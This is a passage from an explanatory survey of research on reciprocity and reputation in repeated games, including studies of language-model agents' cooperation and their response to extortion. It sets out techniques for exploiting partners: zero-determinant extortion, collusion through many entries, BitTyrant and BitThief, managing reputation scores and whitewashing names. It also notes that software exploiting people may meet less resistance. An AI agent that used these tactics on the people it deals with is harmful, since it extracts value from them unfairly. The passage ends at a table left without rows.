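The theorem also does not determine how long each phase lasts, and cooperation might last a very long time. In Nowak's simulations, players usually copied someone with a higher payoff but sometimes tried a random new strategy. The game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player gives up some payoff so that the partner gains slightly more. Cooperation among reciprocators typically broke down because they drifted into leniency, as expected from the argument above. In populations of 1,000 under strong selection, however, cooperation prevailed nearly all the time if players tried a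 new strategy in 0.5% to 5% of updates. New strategies kept the population diverse, which slowed the drift towards unconditional cooperation. Cooperation tended to fail in populations of 100.

This is good evidence that the cycle need not dominate in practice, although the result depends on where new strategies come from. Nowak's simulations more often introduced strategies with probabilities close to 0 or 1, and drawing evenly from all possible strategies made the process much less effective. The results also suggest that removing unusual agents from a population to raise its cooperation rate could be dangerous, because a more uniform population may lose its defences faster.

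Agents that learn individually may not learn to reciprocate. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2021) simulated pairs of learners who repeatedly tried a small change to their strategy and kept it if it raised their own payoff. Cooperating lost the cooperator 1 point and gave the partner 2. Only about 6% of 100,000 runs from random starting strategies ended in mutual cooperation. Most pairs did reach it when one learner instead tried to raise the pair's total payoff if the two earned similar amounts, and to narrow the gap if they did not. When both learners started by always defecting, two selfish learners never escaped mutual defection, but pairs with one of these less selfish learners reliably did. The less selfish learner occasionally cooperated at its own expense until it found a conditional strategy that made cooperation worthwhile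 for its partner.

### Language models with longer memories

Tit-for-tat, its generous version and win-stay, lose-shift use only the last round, so a longer record would not change how they play. A language model agent can respond to everything in the record. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the record helps. They had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and told the copies that another round was very likely. The agents saw between 0 and 80 past rounds and wrote out their reasoning before each move. Liu and colleagues used seven openly available models, none among the strongest of 2026, and ran each setting three times.

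The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game in which players pay into a shared pot, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, where cooperation means making the highest claim. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as agents saw more history. In the other 10 it stayed at 95% or above. These are some of the cooperation rates:

| Game and model | 2 past rounds visible | 80 past rounds visible |
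|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 85.3% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, each of the other five models | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| Trust game, Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% |

Payoffs can fall too, as when Gemma-3-12B's cumulative reward in the trust game dropped from 8.59 to 5.19. But the "curse" is far from universal, and most of the models were immune to it in the prisoner's dilemma. With no history, these models' cooperation rates in that game ranged from 3% to 82%, so some memory clearly helped.

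Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to a retaliation spiral, in which an occasional defection provokes another and both stay visible for many rounds. To separate the content of the record from its length, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, which is strong evidence that the content mattered. They also paired an agent shown 2 past rounds with one shown 80. The agent with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout.

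Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round without it and in 6.9% of rounds with it. As the history grew, words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer in the models' reasoning, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common. This shift in wording is weaker evidence about the cause of the decline, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its choice.

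Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, reaching 100% in the prisoner's dilemma. They chose the examples for their reasoning, not for the move that followed, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned either to forgive or to cooperate whatever happens. Its copies almost never defect when they play each other, so these games can't show which it learned, and only forgiveness would protect it from a defector.

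### Populations of strategies that language models write

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) studied selection among strategies instead of adaptation during play. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They did this under three kinds of prompt: a direct request, a request disguised as a real-world situation, and a request followed by self-criticism and revision. The models then turned the strategies into code, which played 1,000-round matches with the standard payoffs. In half the conditions, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

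Populations of 12 agents then evolved. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a strategy with that attitude for each match. Attitudes that earned more were more likely to spread, and a run ended when one attitude had taken over the population. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 runs, as a range across the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

| Aggressive agents at the start | Takeovers expected by chance | Takeovers without errors | Takeovers with errors |
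|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggressive strategies always did worse than chance, even when they started as a large majority. Errors helped them in nearly every case. When strategy types started in equal numbers, errors made aggressive takeovers more common in all 12 combinations and raised them above the level expected by chance in three. GPT-5.4 Mini's revised strategies led to a cooperative takeover in 70% of runs without errors and 42% with them. Strategies that start by cooperating can therefore succeed against aggressive ones but still be fragile when moves go wrong.

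The experiment also contains something close to neutral drift. With the direct prompt and no errors, Claude's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other in about 99% of moves, and each took over in 49% of runs. Chance would produce an even split between two attitudes that earn the same. But no new strategies appeared during a run, so the experiment could not test whether defectors would later invade the winners. The strategies were also fixed, so the results are weak evidence of how a language model would respond to a mistake while playing.

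Differences between models could also come from programming skill as well as from a tendency to cooperate, because each company's model wrote the code for its own strategies. The strategies' labels describe what the prompt asked for and can be misleading. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's "aggressive" strategies cooperated with each other 41% of the time.

Related studies only partly agree with these results. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Payne and Alloui-Cros also found Gemini models more aggressive and OpenAI models more cooperative in evolutionary tournaments. But when Willis and colleagues, who designed the original version of the 12-agent experiment, later simulated hundreds of agents that copied successful strategies from each other, newer models made outcomes worse for the group. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the larger population or the different form of selection explains the conflict.

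### Where reciprocity evolves most readily

Unconditional cooperation is still not a better rule, because reciprocity limits what a defector can gain. That protection may explain much of reciprocity's success. *Reciprocity evolves more readily in competitive than cooperative socio-ecologies* (Romano, Saral and De Dreu, 2025) describes simulations of 240 agents, some of whom earned most from mutual cooperation and others by defecting on a cooperator. Romano and colleagues varied the share of agents who gained most by defecting from none to all, and let strategies that match a partner's behaviour compete with unconditional strategies and with strategies that do the opposite of what the partner did.

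Matching evolved more readily when more agents stood to gain from exploiting others. This also held for tit-for-tat in particular and in the standard prisoner's dilemma. The result supports reciprocity as a defence against exploitation, but weakens the case for using the amount of reciprocity in a group as a proxy for welfare. Someone comparing two groups on that measure could rate the one with more would-be exploiters as more cooperative.

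## How can agents exploit partners who reciprocate?

Reciprocity protects agents better against constant defectors than against a partner who returns most of their cooperation but not all of it, because refusing to deal with such a partner can leave an agent worse off than giving in. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can withhold cooperation in a way that fixes the relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does.

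### How one player can control both payoffs

Press and Dyson's method uses memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of that round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). A partner with a longer memory has no advantage over a memory-one player, because Press and Dyson proved that for any long-memory strategy, some short-memory strategy would produce the same average scores against that player.

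Suppose Ann cooperates with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ after the four results, and v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ are the shares of rounds that end in each of them over a very long game. Ann's cooperation rate is v₁ + v₂. It is also v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄, since the result of each round sets her chance of cooperating in the next. These two expressions must be equal, so:

v₁(p₁ − 1) + v₂(p₂ − 1) + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄ = 0

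Her partner Bob can change the shares, but he cannot make this equation false. Ann can therefore choose her probabilities to link their payoffs. Suppose she wants her gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be χ times Bob's gain. For each of the four results, she calculates:

φ × [(Ann's payoff − 1) − χ × (Bob's payoff − 1)]

Here φ is a small positive number that keeps her probabilities between 0 and 1. She sets p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃ and p₄ equal to the four answers. By the first equation, the answers must then average zero over the game, which means that:

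Ann's average − 1 = χ × (Bob's average − 1)

Press and Dyson called strategies that enforce a linear relation of this kind "zero-determinant" because they derived the result by setting the determinant of a matrix to zero. A strategy that enforces the relation above with χ greater than 1 is extortionate, and χ is its extortion factor. Tit-for-tat is the fair case, with χ = 1.

The table shows the calculation for an extortion factor of 3, with φ = 1/26.

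| Result (Ann, Bob) | Payoffs (Ann, Bob) | (Ann's − 1) − 3 × (Bob's − 1) | Divided by 26 | Ann's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 3 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | 0, 5 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Bob always cooperates, Ann switches from cooperation to defection with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26, so in the long run she cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. She then averages 41/11 points, or about 3.73, and Bob averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Her gain over 1 point is 30/11, three times his gain of 10/11, as the extortion factor requires.

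Together they cooperate in 82% of their moves and earn 5.64 points a round, close to the maximum of 6. Someone who looked only at the cooperation rate or the total payoff would probably think the pair was doing well. Ann also seems to reciprocate, if slightly unreliably, because she usually continues mutual cooperation and forgives half of the defections that occur when she cooperates.

Bob cannot gain by defecting. Ann loses three points for every point he gives up, but if he always defects, they both end up with 1. How much Ann earns depends on Bob's strategy, as the next table shows for the same extortioner over a long game.

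| Bob's strategy | Ann's average | Bob's average | Cooperation rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 82% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving a third of defections | 2.62 | 1.54 | 46% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 30% |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| The same extortionate strategy | 1 | 1 | 0% |

If Bob plays tit-for-tat, Ann can't get ahead of him, but they both end up defecting. Tit-for-tat keeps their average payoffs equal, and with an extortion factor of 3 the averages can be equal only at 1 point each. Ann earns at least as much as Bob in all of these pairings, but she earns more than the 3 points of mutual cooperation only against the unconditional cooperator.

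### Partners who learn

Extortion is most dangerous to a partner who adapts to it. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5 against a learner who made small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its own score. In a large number of runs, the learner always ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94, though Press and Dyson had no proof that this must happen from every starting point. The learner's score kept rising, so someone who checked only for improvement would have found nothing wrong.

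A zero-determinant player can also set the partner's score. If Ann cooperates with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after CC, CD, DC and DD, Bob averages exactly 2 points whatever he does. With other probabilities she can set his average anywhere from 1 to 3, but she cannot set her own score this way. Press and Dyson pointed out that she could change his score slowly in response to an arbitrary feature of his behaviour, which would train him to show that feature. A designer who rewards Bob for his payoff would then let Ann decide what he learns.

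If Bob realises that Ann might respond to him, he can also refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. This resembles the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Refusing makes sense only if Ann can still change her strategy, because otherwise Bob loses points without getting better terms.

### Why extortion often fails

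*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) found that extortion is unstable in large populations because two extortioners earn only 1 point each from one another. An unconditional cooperator who joins a large group of extortioners with an extortion factor of 3 earns 1.91 points from each of them, so cooperation can spread. Extortion can persist in very small populations. With only two players, for example, an extortioner only has to earn more than its partner for its strategy to be the more successful one.

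Extortioners can help a population escape mutual defection. Like suspicious tit-for-tat players, they can spread by chance among constant defectors, and cooperators can then invade. When Hilbe and colleagues removed extortionate strategies from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size they tested.

Extortion also did badly in the tournament of 204 strategies that Knight and colleagues ran. Three strategies with extortion factors of 2, 3 and 4 outscored their opponents in about 86% of matches but finished 200th to 202nd by total score. They averaged about 1.8 points a round, compared with 2.94 for the winner. The best strategies, which researchers had trained to maximise their total scores, learned to extort some weak opponents and cooperate with strong ones. A designer who tested these agents only against each other would have missed the extortion.

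Some strategies make extortion unprofitable. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner earns less from it by demanding more. Suppose Bob always cooperates after Ann does, but cooperates with probability only 1/8 after she exploits him and 1/4 after both defect. This is a "generous" zero-determinant strategy, under which Bob always falls twice as far below 3 points as Ann does. Combining his equation with hers gives:

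Ann's average = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1)

With a factor of 1.5, Ann earns 2.5 points and Bob earns 2. If she raises the factor to 3, she earns 2.2 and he earns 1.4. She does best by lowering it towards 1, where both approach 3. At a factor of 3, Bob scores less by resisting than by giving in, which would have earned him 1.91. Resisting benefits him only if Ann cares about her own total and can learn from it.

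Chen and Fu showed that every zero-determinant strategy more generous than an extortionate one is unbending. A strategy found by an optimisation algorithm, which came fourth in Knight and colleagues' tournament, is also unbending. Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only when a defector and the cooperator it exploits earn less in total than two defectors do, which is not true of the standard payoffs. In simulated populations of 100, extortion almost vanished under strong selection when unbending strategies were present. When both players adapted, unbending players could still enforce fairness if they kept some of their resistance.

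### Do people give in?

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people respond as the theory predicts. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their partner was a program. Whichever program they faced, they would have earned the most money by cooperating in every round.

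The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and 67.7% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortionate program refused to cooperate at all. Their refusal punished the program at their own expense, since cooperating 10% less often against the stronger extortioner cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

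A later experiment found conditions under which people do give in. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), 256 students played against either the stronger extortionate program or the stronger generous one from the 2014 study. The eight groups of 32 students differed in which program they faced, whether the game lasted 60 or 500 rounds, and whether they knew that they were playing against a computer.

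Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds. In those games, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26, although students cooperated about equally often with both (68% and 65% of rounds). Students facing the extortionate program cooperated more as the game went on, and it averaged 3.13 points in the last 60 rounds. Over the whole game, it earned slightly less than the 3 points per round that steady mutual cooperation would have earned.

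Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine, and that they need time to learn how a partly random strategy works. This is plausible because neither knowing the opponent was a computer nor playing a long game was enough on its own. An agent that openly identifies itself as software may therefore meet less resistance when it exploits people.

Rewarding people for out-earning their partners can also reduce cooperation. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had students play 49 rounds against each other. In some pairs, one or both players could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than their partner. Players cooperated in 55% of rounds when no bonus was available and 35% when one was. Mutual defection rose from 24% of rounds to about 45%.

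Some players who won the bonus behaved like extortioners, and they did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted. They earned less from the game than players with generous partners in the no-bonus pairs, and came out ahead only with the bonus. The groups were small, and Becks and Milinski inferred the strategies from patterns in the payoffs, so the evidence for extortion in the strict sense is limited. The effect of the bonus on cooperation is clearer. It rewarded players for beating their partner, and everyone's average earnings from the game fell.

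Unequal power has a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), players with more power than their peers quickly began to exploit them, and earned substantially more than equally powerful players who did not extort.

### Do language models resist extortion?

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested language model agents against the four programs from the 2014 experiment. They used five small, openly available models, three of which write out extended reasoning before answering. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. The table compares how often the models cooperated, in percentage points.

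| Model | Cooperation with generous programs minus cooperation with extortionate ones | Change in cooperation after the partner exploits it, compared with after mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +53 | −93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +33 | −47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +2 | −9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +7 | −14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 | +28 |

The students in the 2014 experiment cooperated about 34 points more with generous partners than with extortioners, a gap close to the DeepSeek model's. Olmo and Gemma cooperated almost equally with both, and Llama cooperated more with the extortioners. Jung and colleagues call the behaviour of the two models without extended reasoning "passive compliance".

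The reasoning models had a different problem. Qwen often assumed that its partner had a fixed chance of cooperating, calculated that defection scored higher in the current round, and ignored how its move would affect later rounds. Against extortioners, the reasoning models' games ended close to mutual defection. When Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, its gap between generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 points, but the same reminder did not help Llama.

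However, a large gap does not necessarily indicate good play. None of the four programs could change its strategy, so over a long game a model would earn the most by cooperating with all of them. Resisting an extortioner is useful only if the extortioner might adapt. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because the models knew the game would last exactly 30 rounds, which gave them a reason to defect that the students did not have.

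### Sixty entries and one winner

Agents can also exploit reciprocators by working as a team. *The Art of War* reports Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze's finding that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations, but can be effective if players can identify their opponent's type and adjust to it. A University of Southampton team used a simpler form of recognition in a 2004 tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work.

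The organisers allowed several entries from one team, and Southampton submitted 60 of the 223 programs. Each opened with a sequence of about five to ten moves that other Southampton programs could recognise. When two of them met, one could keep cooperating while the designated winner kept defecting and earned 5 points a round. Against other teams' programs, they defected to hold down their opponents' scores. Southampton took the top three places, while many of its other entries finished near the bottom.

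A simplified version shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose one of the 60 entries is the winner and the other 59 are helpers, and ignore the opening moves. Let the winner and all 163 outsiders cooperate fully with each other. The winner and any given outsider then each earn 3 points a round from 163 opponents. The winner also gets 5 points a round from each of the 59 helpers, while the outsider gets at most 1 by defecting against them. Their averages are:

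Winner: (163 × 3 + 59 × 5)/222 = 3.53

Outsider: (163 × 3 + 59 × 1)/222 = 2.47

The winner treats outsiders exactly as outsiders treat each other, so its higher score doesn't measure how well it plays against them. Each helper gives up its own score, and the winner and helper together earn 5 points instead of the 6 available from mutual cooperation. These losses did not matter to the team because the tournament ranked individual programs. Anyone who can easily create false identities could use the same method without real teammates.

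### BitTorrent's version of tit-for-tat

BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that Bram Cohen released in 2001, has been a large practical test of reciprocity. It divides a file into pieces, and people downloading the file send each other the pieces they already have. Uploading uses bandwidth, so each user would prefer to download without giving anything back. To discourage this, a standard BitTorrent program sends data to the few users who have recently sent it data fastest. It also regularly sends data to a randomly chosen user, which helps it find better partners and gives newcomers their first pieces.

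People call this rule tit-for-tat, but it differs from Axelrod's strategy because a program usually divides its upload capacity equally among its chosen partners, however much each sends. Suppose a user uploads 100 kilobytes a second to five partners, who each get 20, and the slowest sends back 8. A newcomer who sends 9 can take that partner's place and receive 20, and would receive no more by sending 30.

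In 2007, Michael Piatek and colleagues built BitTyrant, a file-sharing program that exploits partners who reciprocate. It estimates the lowest upload rate that will keep each partner sending data, and favours partners who send the most data in return for the least. In real downloads, a user with an upload capacity of one megabit per second saw a median performance gain of 70%. They also found that if everyone used a strategic program, average performance could fall below that of the standard programs, because users would stop contributing more than their own downloads required.

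Thomas Locher and colleagues went further in 2006 with BitThief, which never uploads real data. It contacts far more users than a normal program, so it collects many of the turns they give out at random. It also downloads from users who already have the whole file and ask for nothing back. BitThief could download complete files at high speeds, even when no user with a complete copy was present. Upload capacity is limited, so the capacity BitThief used was unavailable to other users.

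BitTorrent could stop some of this by no longer uploading to random users, but newcomers would then have no way to start. They have no pieces to offer, so other users' programs cannot easily tell them from BitThief at first.

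## Do reputation scores still inform once agents act to raise them?

BitTorrent users judge each partner by their own dealings with it, so they know nothing about a newcomer. A reputation score lets them draw on other people's dealings too. This makes indirect reciprocity possible, where you help someone who has helped others, and later a third person helps you because you did. Researchers usually study this with the donation game. Two players meet at random, and one of them, the donor, chooses whether to give up some payoff so that the other, the recipient, gains a larger amount. They may never meet again, so the donor can't count on the recipient to return the favour.

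### Why image scoring protects defectors

The simplest scoring rule is image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. Helping raises a donor's score, refusing lowers it, and donors help only recipients with a high enough score. Suppose helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. A donor who refuses saves 1, but misses out on 5 later if the next donor knows about the refusal and refuses in turn. Helping is therefore the better choice if donors know a recipient's reputation more than one time in five. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021) gives the general condition as q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing someone's reputation, c is the donor's loss from helping and b is the recipient's gain.

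This works only if donors refuse people with low scores, and under image scoring they have a reason not to. Suppose Dan never helps anyone, and Ann meets him as a donor. If she refuses, she keeps 1 point but lowers her own score, which could make her lose out on 5 points at her next meeting. If she helps, she gives up 1 point and raises her score, so she does better by helping. If every donor reasons this way, Ann gains 4 points for each time she plays both roles, while Dan gets 5 points whenever he is the recipient and never gives any up, even though his low score is accurate.

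A reputation score based on how often an agent helps misleads anyone who uses it to choose agents. If a fifth of recipients are defectors, an agent that refuses only defectors scores 80%, while an agent that helps everyone scores 100%. A designer who keeps the top scorers will keep the agents that support defectors.

### Judging a refusal by its recipient

The usual fix is to take the recipient's reputation into account. The table shows how observers judge the donor under image scoring and under two norms that do this.

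| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Under simple standing or stern judging, Ann can refuse Dan and keep her good name, so the sanction against him returns.

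Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for all the norms that work this way. They let the judgement depend on the donor's previous reputation, the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Each of these has two possible values, which makes eight situations and 2⁸ = 256 ways to judge them. There are also 16 rules for when to help, since a donor's choice can depend on both players' reputations. Eight of the 4,096 combinations, known as the "leading eight", keep cooperation stable. They include simple standing and stern judging. Under all eight, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays good.

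People seem to apply this distinction only partly. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors in 16 scenarios. Participants judged a refusal more harshly when the recipient had a good record than a bad one. But the earlier experiments that Tateishi and Imada review gave conflicting results. In one, conditional cooperators who looked only at whether someone had helped were about twice as common as those who also considered whom that person had helped. Refusing a defector may therefore still damage a person's reputation, though less than image scoring implies.

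### How one disagreement spreads

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone shares the same opinion of everyone else, as they would if a central authority published the ratings. Agents who judge for themselves sometimes miss or misread what happened. Suppose everyone uses stern judging, and Ann refuses to help Cara because she wrongly believes that Cara is bad. Bob, who thinks Cara is good, sees an unjustified refusal and decides that Ann is bad. When Bob later refuses to help Ann, anyone who still thinks Ann is good decides that Bob is bad.

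The population can split into two camps that refuse to help each other, and under stern judging the split sustains itself. Each camp sees its own members helping good agents and refusing bad ones, and the other camp's members doing the opposite. If the camps are large and equal in size, agents refuse about half of all requests and lose half of the possible gains, although all of them follow the norm exactly. Simple standing can end the split because observers approve of a donor who helps a bad recipient, so when members of one camp help each other, the other camp's opinion of them improves.

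*The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* reaches the related conclusion that, under private judgement, the stable cooperative norms let a good donor help a bad recipient and keep its good reputation, which only half of the leading eight norms do. In the model of *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations*, populations can become polarised even without noise or false gossip.

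Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated all eight norms under private judgement. Each onlooker saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of those. A player who helped lost 1 point, and the recipient gained 5. Each simulation tested one norm with 50 players, who could follow it, always help or always refuse, and who tended to copy players who earned more. The table shows, for each norm, how common the norm and constant refusal were over the long run.

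| Norm | Can a bad agent become good by refusing another bad agent? | Use of the norm | Constant refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | No | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| L2, consistent standing | No | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| L3, simple standing | Yes | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| L4 | Yes | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| L5 | Yes | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Yes | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L7, staying | No | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| L8, judging | No | 50.0% | 50.0% |

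The four norms marked "yes" almost disappeared. Under these norms, a defector can gain a good reputation without changing its behaviour, because it only has to refuse to help another defector. This becomes easier as the number of defectors grows. When Hilbe and colleagues fixed the strategies and made a third of the players constant defectors, players using these four norms judged between 31% and 50% of the defectors to be good.

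L8 survived half of the time, but its players came to see everyone as bad and never helped. L1 and L7 went through the cycle seen in direct reciprocity, in which unconditional helpers replace conditional ones and defectors then replace the unconditional helpers. Consistent standing did best, but even when it was common, the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. Its players always recovered from a single disagreement, but often so slowly that new errors occurred first.

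Okada, Sasaki and Nakai also found that private judgement made cooperation less stable (*Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, 2017). In their simulations, players who judge others could coexist stably with unconditional helpers. Hilbe and colleagues saw similar mixtures last for a long time with L1 and L7, but defectors could still invade them by chance.

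A stricter standard for judging groups can give defectors better reputations. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied groups of ten whose members chose whether to contribute to a shared pot. Players considered a group good only if a large enough share of its members had good reputations. When that share was 90%, few groups qualified, so refusing to contribute usually counted as justified. Under the social norms L3 to L6, players then judged more than 70% of those who never contributed to be good. A moderate standard led to the most cooperation.

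### Public records, generosity and graded scores

Public records prevent disagreements because everyone sees the same verdict, even when it is wrong. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms that fail under private judgement may sustain full cooperation if people share and discuss what they know.

Forgiveness helped tit-for-tat players recover from mistakes, so it might help here too. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) tested two forms of it in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. Generous judges sometimes rated an agent as good when the norm called for "bad", and generous donors sometimes helped when the norm called for refusal. The table gives the results for L1 in a mixed population with 5% errors.

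| Misjudgement by L1 players | No generosity | Generous judgement | Generous help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each other to be bad | 11.6% | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Judging defectors to be good | 7.5% | 13.9% | 7.4% |

Generous judgement made both errors more common. A judge who excuses a defector then helps it and condemns others for refusing to help it, so each act of forgiveness can start a new disagreement. Generous help reduced the errors only slightly, and no simulation that used it reached full cooperation.

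Graded scores tolerate observers' mistakes better than binary labels do. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues replaced "good" and "bad" with a score that rises by 1 after each good judgement and falls by 1 after each bad one. On a scale from −5 to 5, for example, an agent counts as good at 0 or above. An agent at 5 still counts as good until it has received six more bad judgements than good ones, so a single misreading rarely matters. With these scores, four of the leading eight norms achieved cooperation rates well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of actions.

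The same tolerance lets a calculating agent cheat. If observers make no mistakes, an agent with a reputation score of 5 can refuse every second good recipient and never fall below 4. It still gets 5 points whenever it is the recipient, but loses only half a point per request on average, so it earns more than an honest agent. With only two grades, it would have a bad reputation after every refusal. Schmid and colleagues measured reputations in mixed populations that contained unconditional helpers and constant defectors, but no agents that managed their scores this way.

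### Ratings on eBay

*Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* points out that buyers are sensitive to sellers' reputations, which is why internet commerce relies heavily on public ratings. A shared record lets everyone see the same ratings, but traders can still influence what others write in it.

For years, eBay let the buyer and seller rate each other after a sale, and each could see the other's rating before giving their own. A seller could wait for the buyer's rating and return a bad one with a bad one. Many dissatisfied buyers therefore had good reason to stay silent, and nearly all ratings were positive. The sellers' reciprocation made the ratings less informative, a problem that Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels analysed in *Engineering Trust* (2013).

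Suppose one seller disappoints 10 of every 100 buyers and another disappoints 30. If all buyers rated honestly, the sellers would have 90% and 70% positive ratings. If fear of retaliation means that only a fifth of the disappointed buyers complain and the rest leave no rating, the figures become 98% and 92%. The better seller still ranks higher, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to about 6. If the worse seller also retaliates more harshly, so that only one of its 30 disappointed buyers complains, its figure rises to 99% and it overtakes the better one.

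In 2007 eBay added detailed ratings that only buyers could give and that sellers could not trace to a particular buyer. In 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Bolton and colleagues ran laboratory tests of one-sided ratings and of a blind system in which neither side saw the other's rating before giving its own. Both systems made ratings more accurate and increased trust and the efficiency of trade. But under one-sided ratings, sellers can no longer use ratings to warn each other about dishonest buyers.

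### Starting again under a new name

An agent can also escape a bad record by taking a new name, which is called whitewashing. Suppose agents can change names without penalty and newcomers start with a good reputation. An agent can then refuse every request, change its name after each refusal and still gain 5 points each time it is helped, without ever losing the 1 point it would give up by helping. Whitewashing also removes low scores from the active accounts, so the average reputation score can rise while behaviour stays the same.

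If newcomers start with a bad reputation, agents gain nothing by whitewashing, but honest newcomers have to help others before anyone helps them. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined this trade-off in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) and concluded that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when names are free. The system could instead charge a fee for each name. In this example, any fee above 1 point would exceed what a whitewasher saves by refusing, and an honest agent would pay it only once.

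### Gossip among language model agents

Someone who controls several names can also have them praise each other. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) included this kind of collusion in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, a study of gossip among language model agents. Nine copies of the same model played a donation game in which a donor could give up 1 point to give the recipient 5. No pair met twice. After each meeting, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The agents were instructed to maximise their own long-term payoff and were not given a norm to follow.

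The table shows how often donors helped when the agents believed the game would continue indefinitely. In the last two columns, donors could also post true or false reports about their own actions.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip by recipients | Gossip and self-reports | Share of self-reports that were honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
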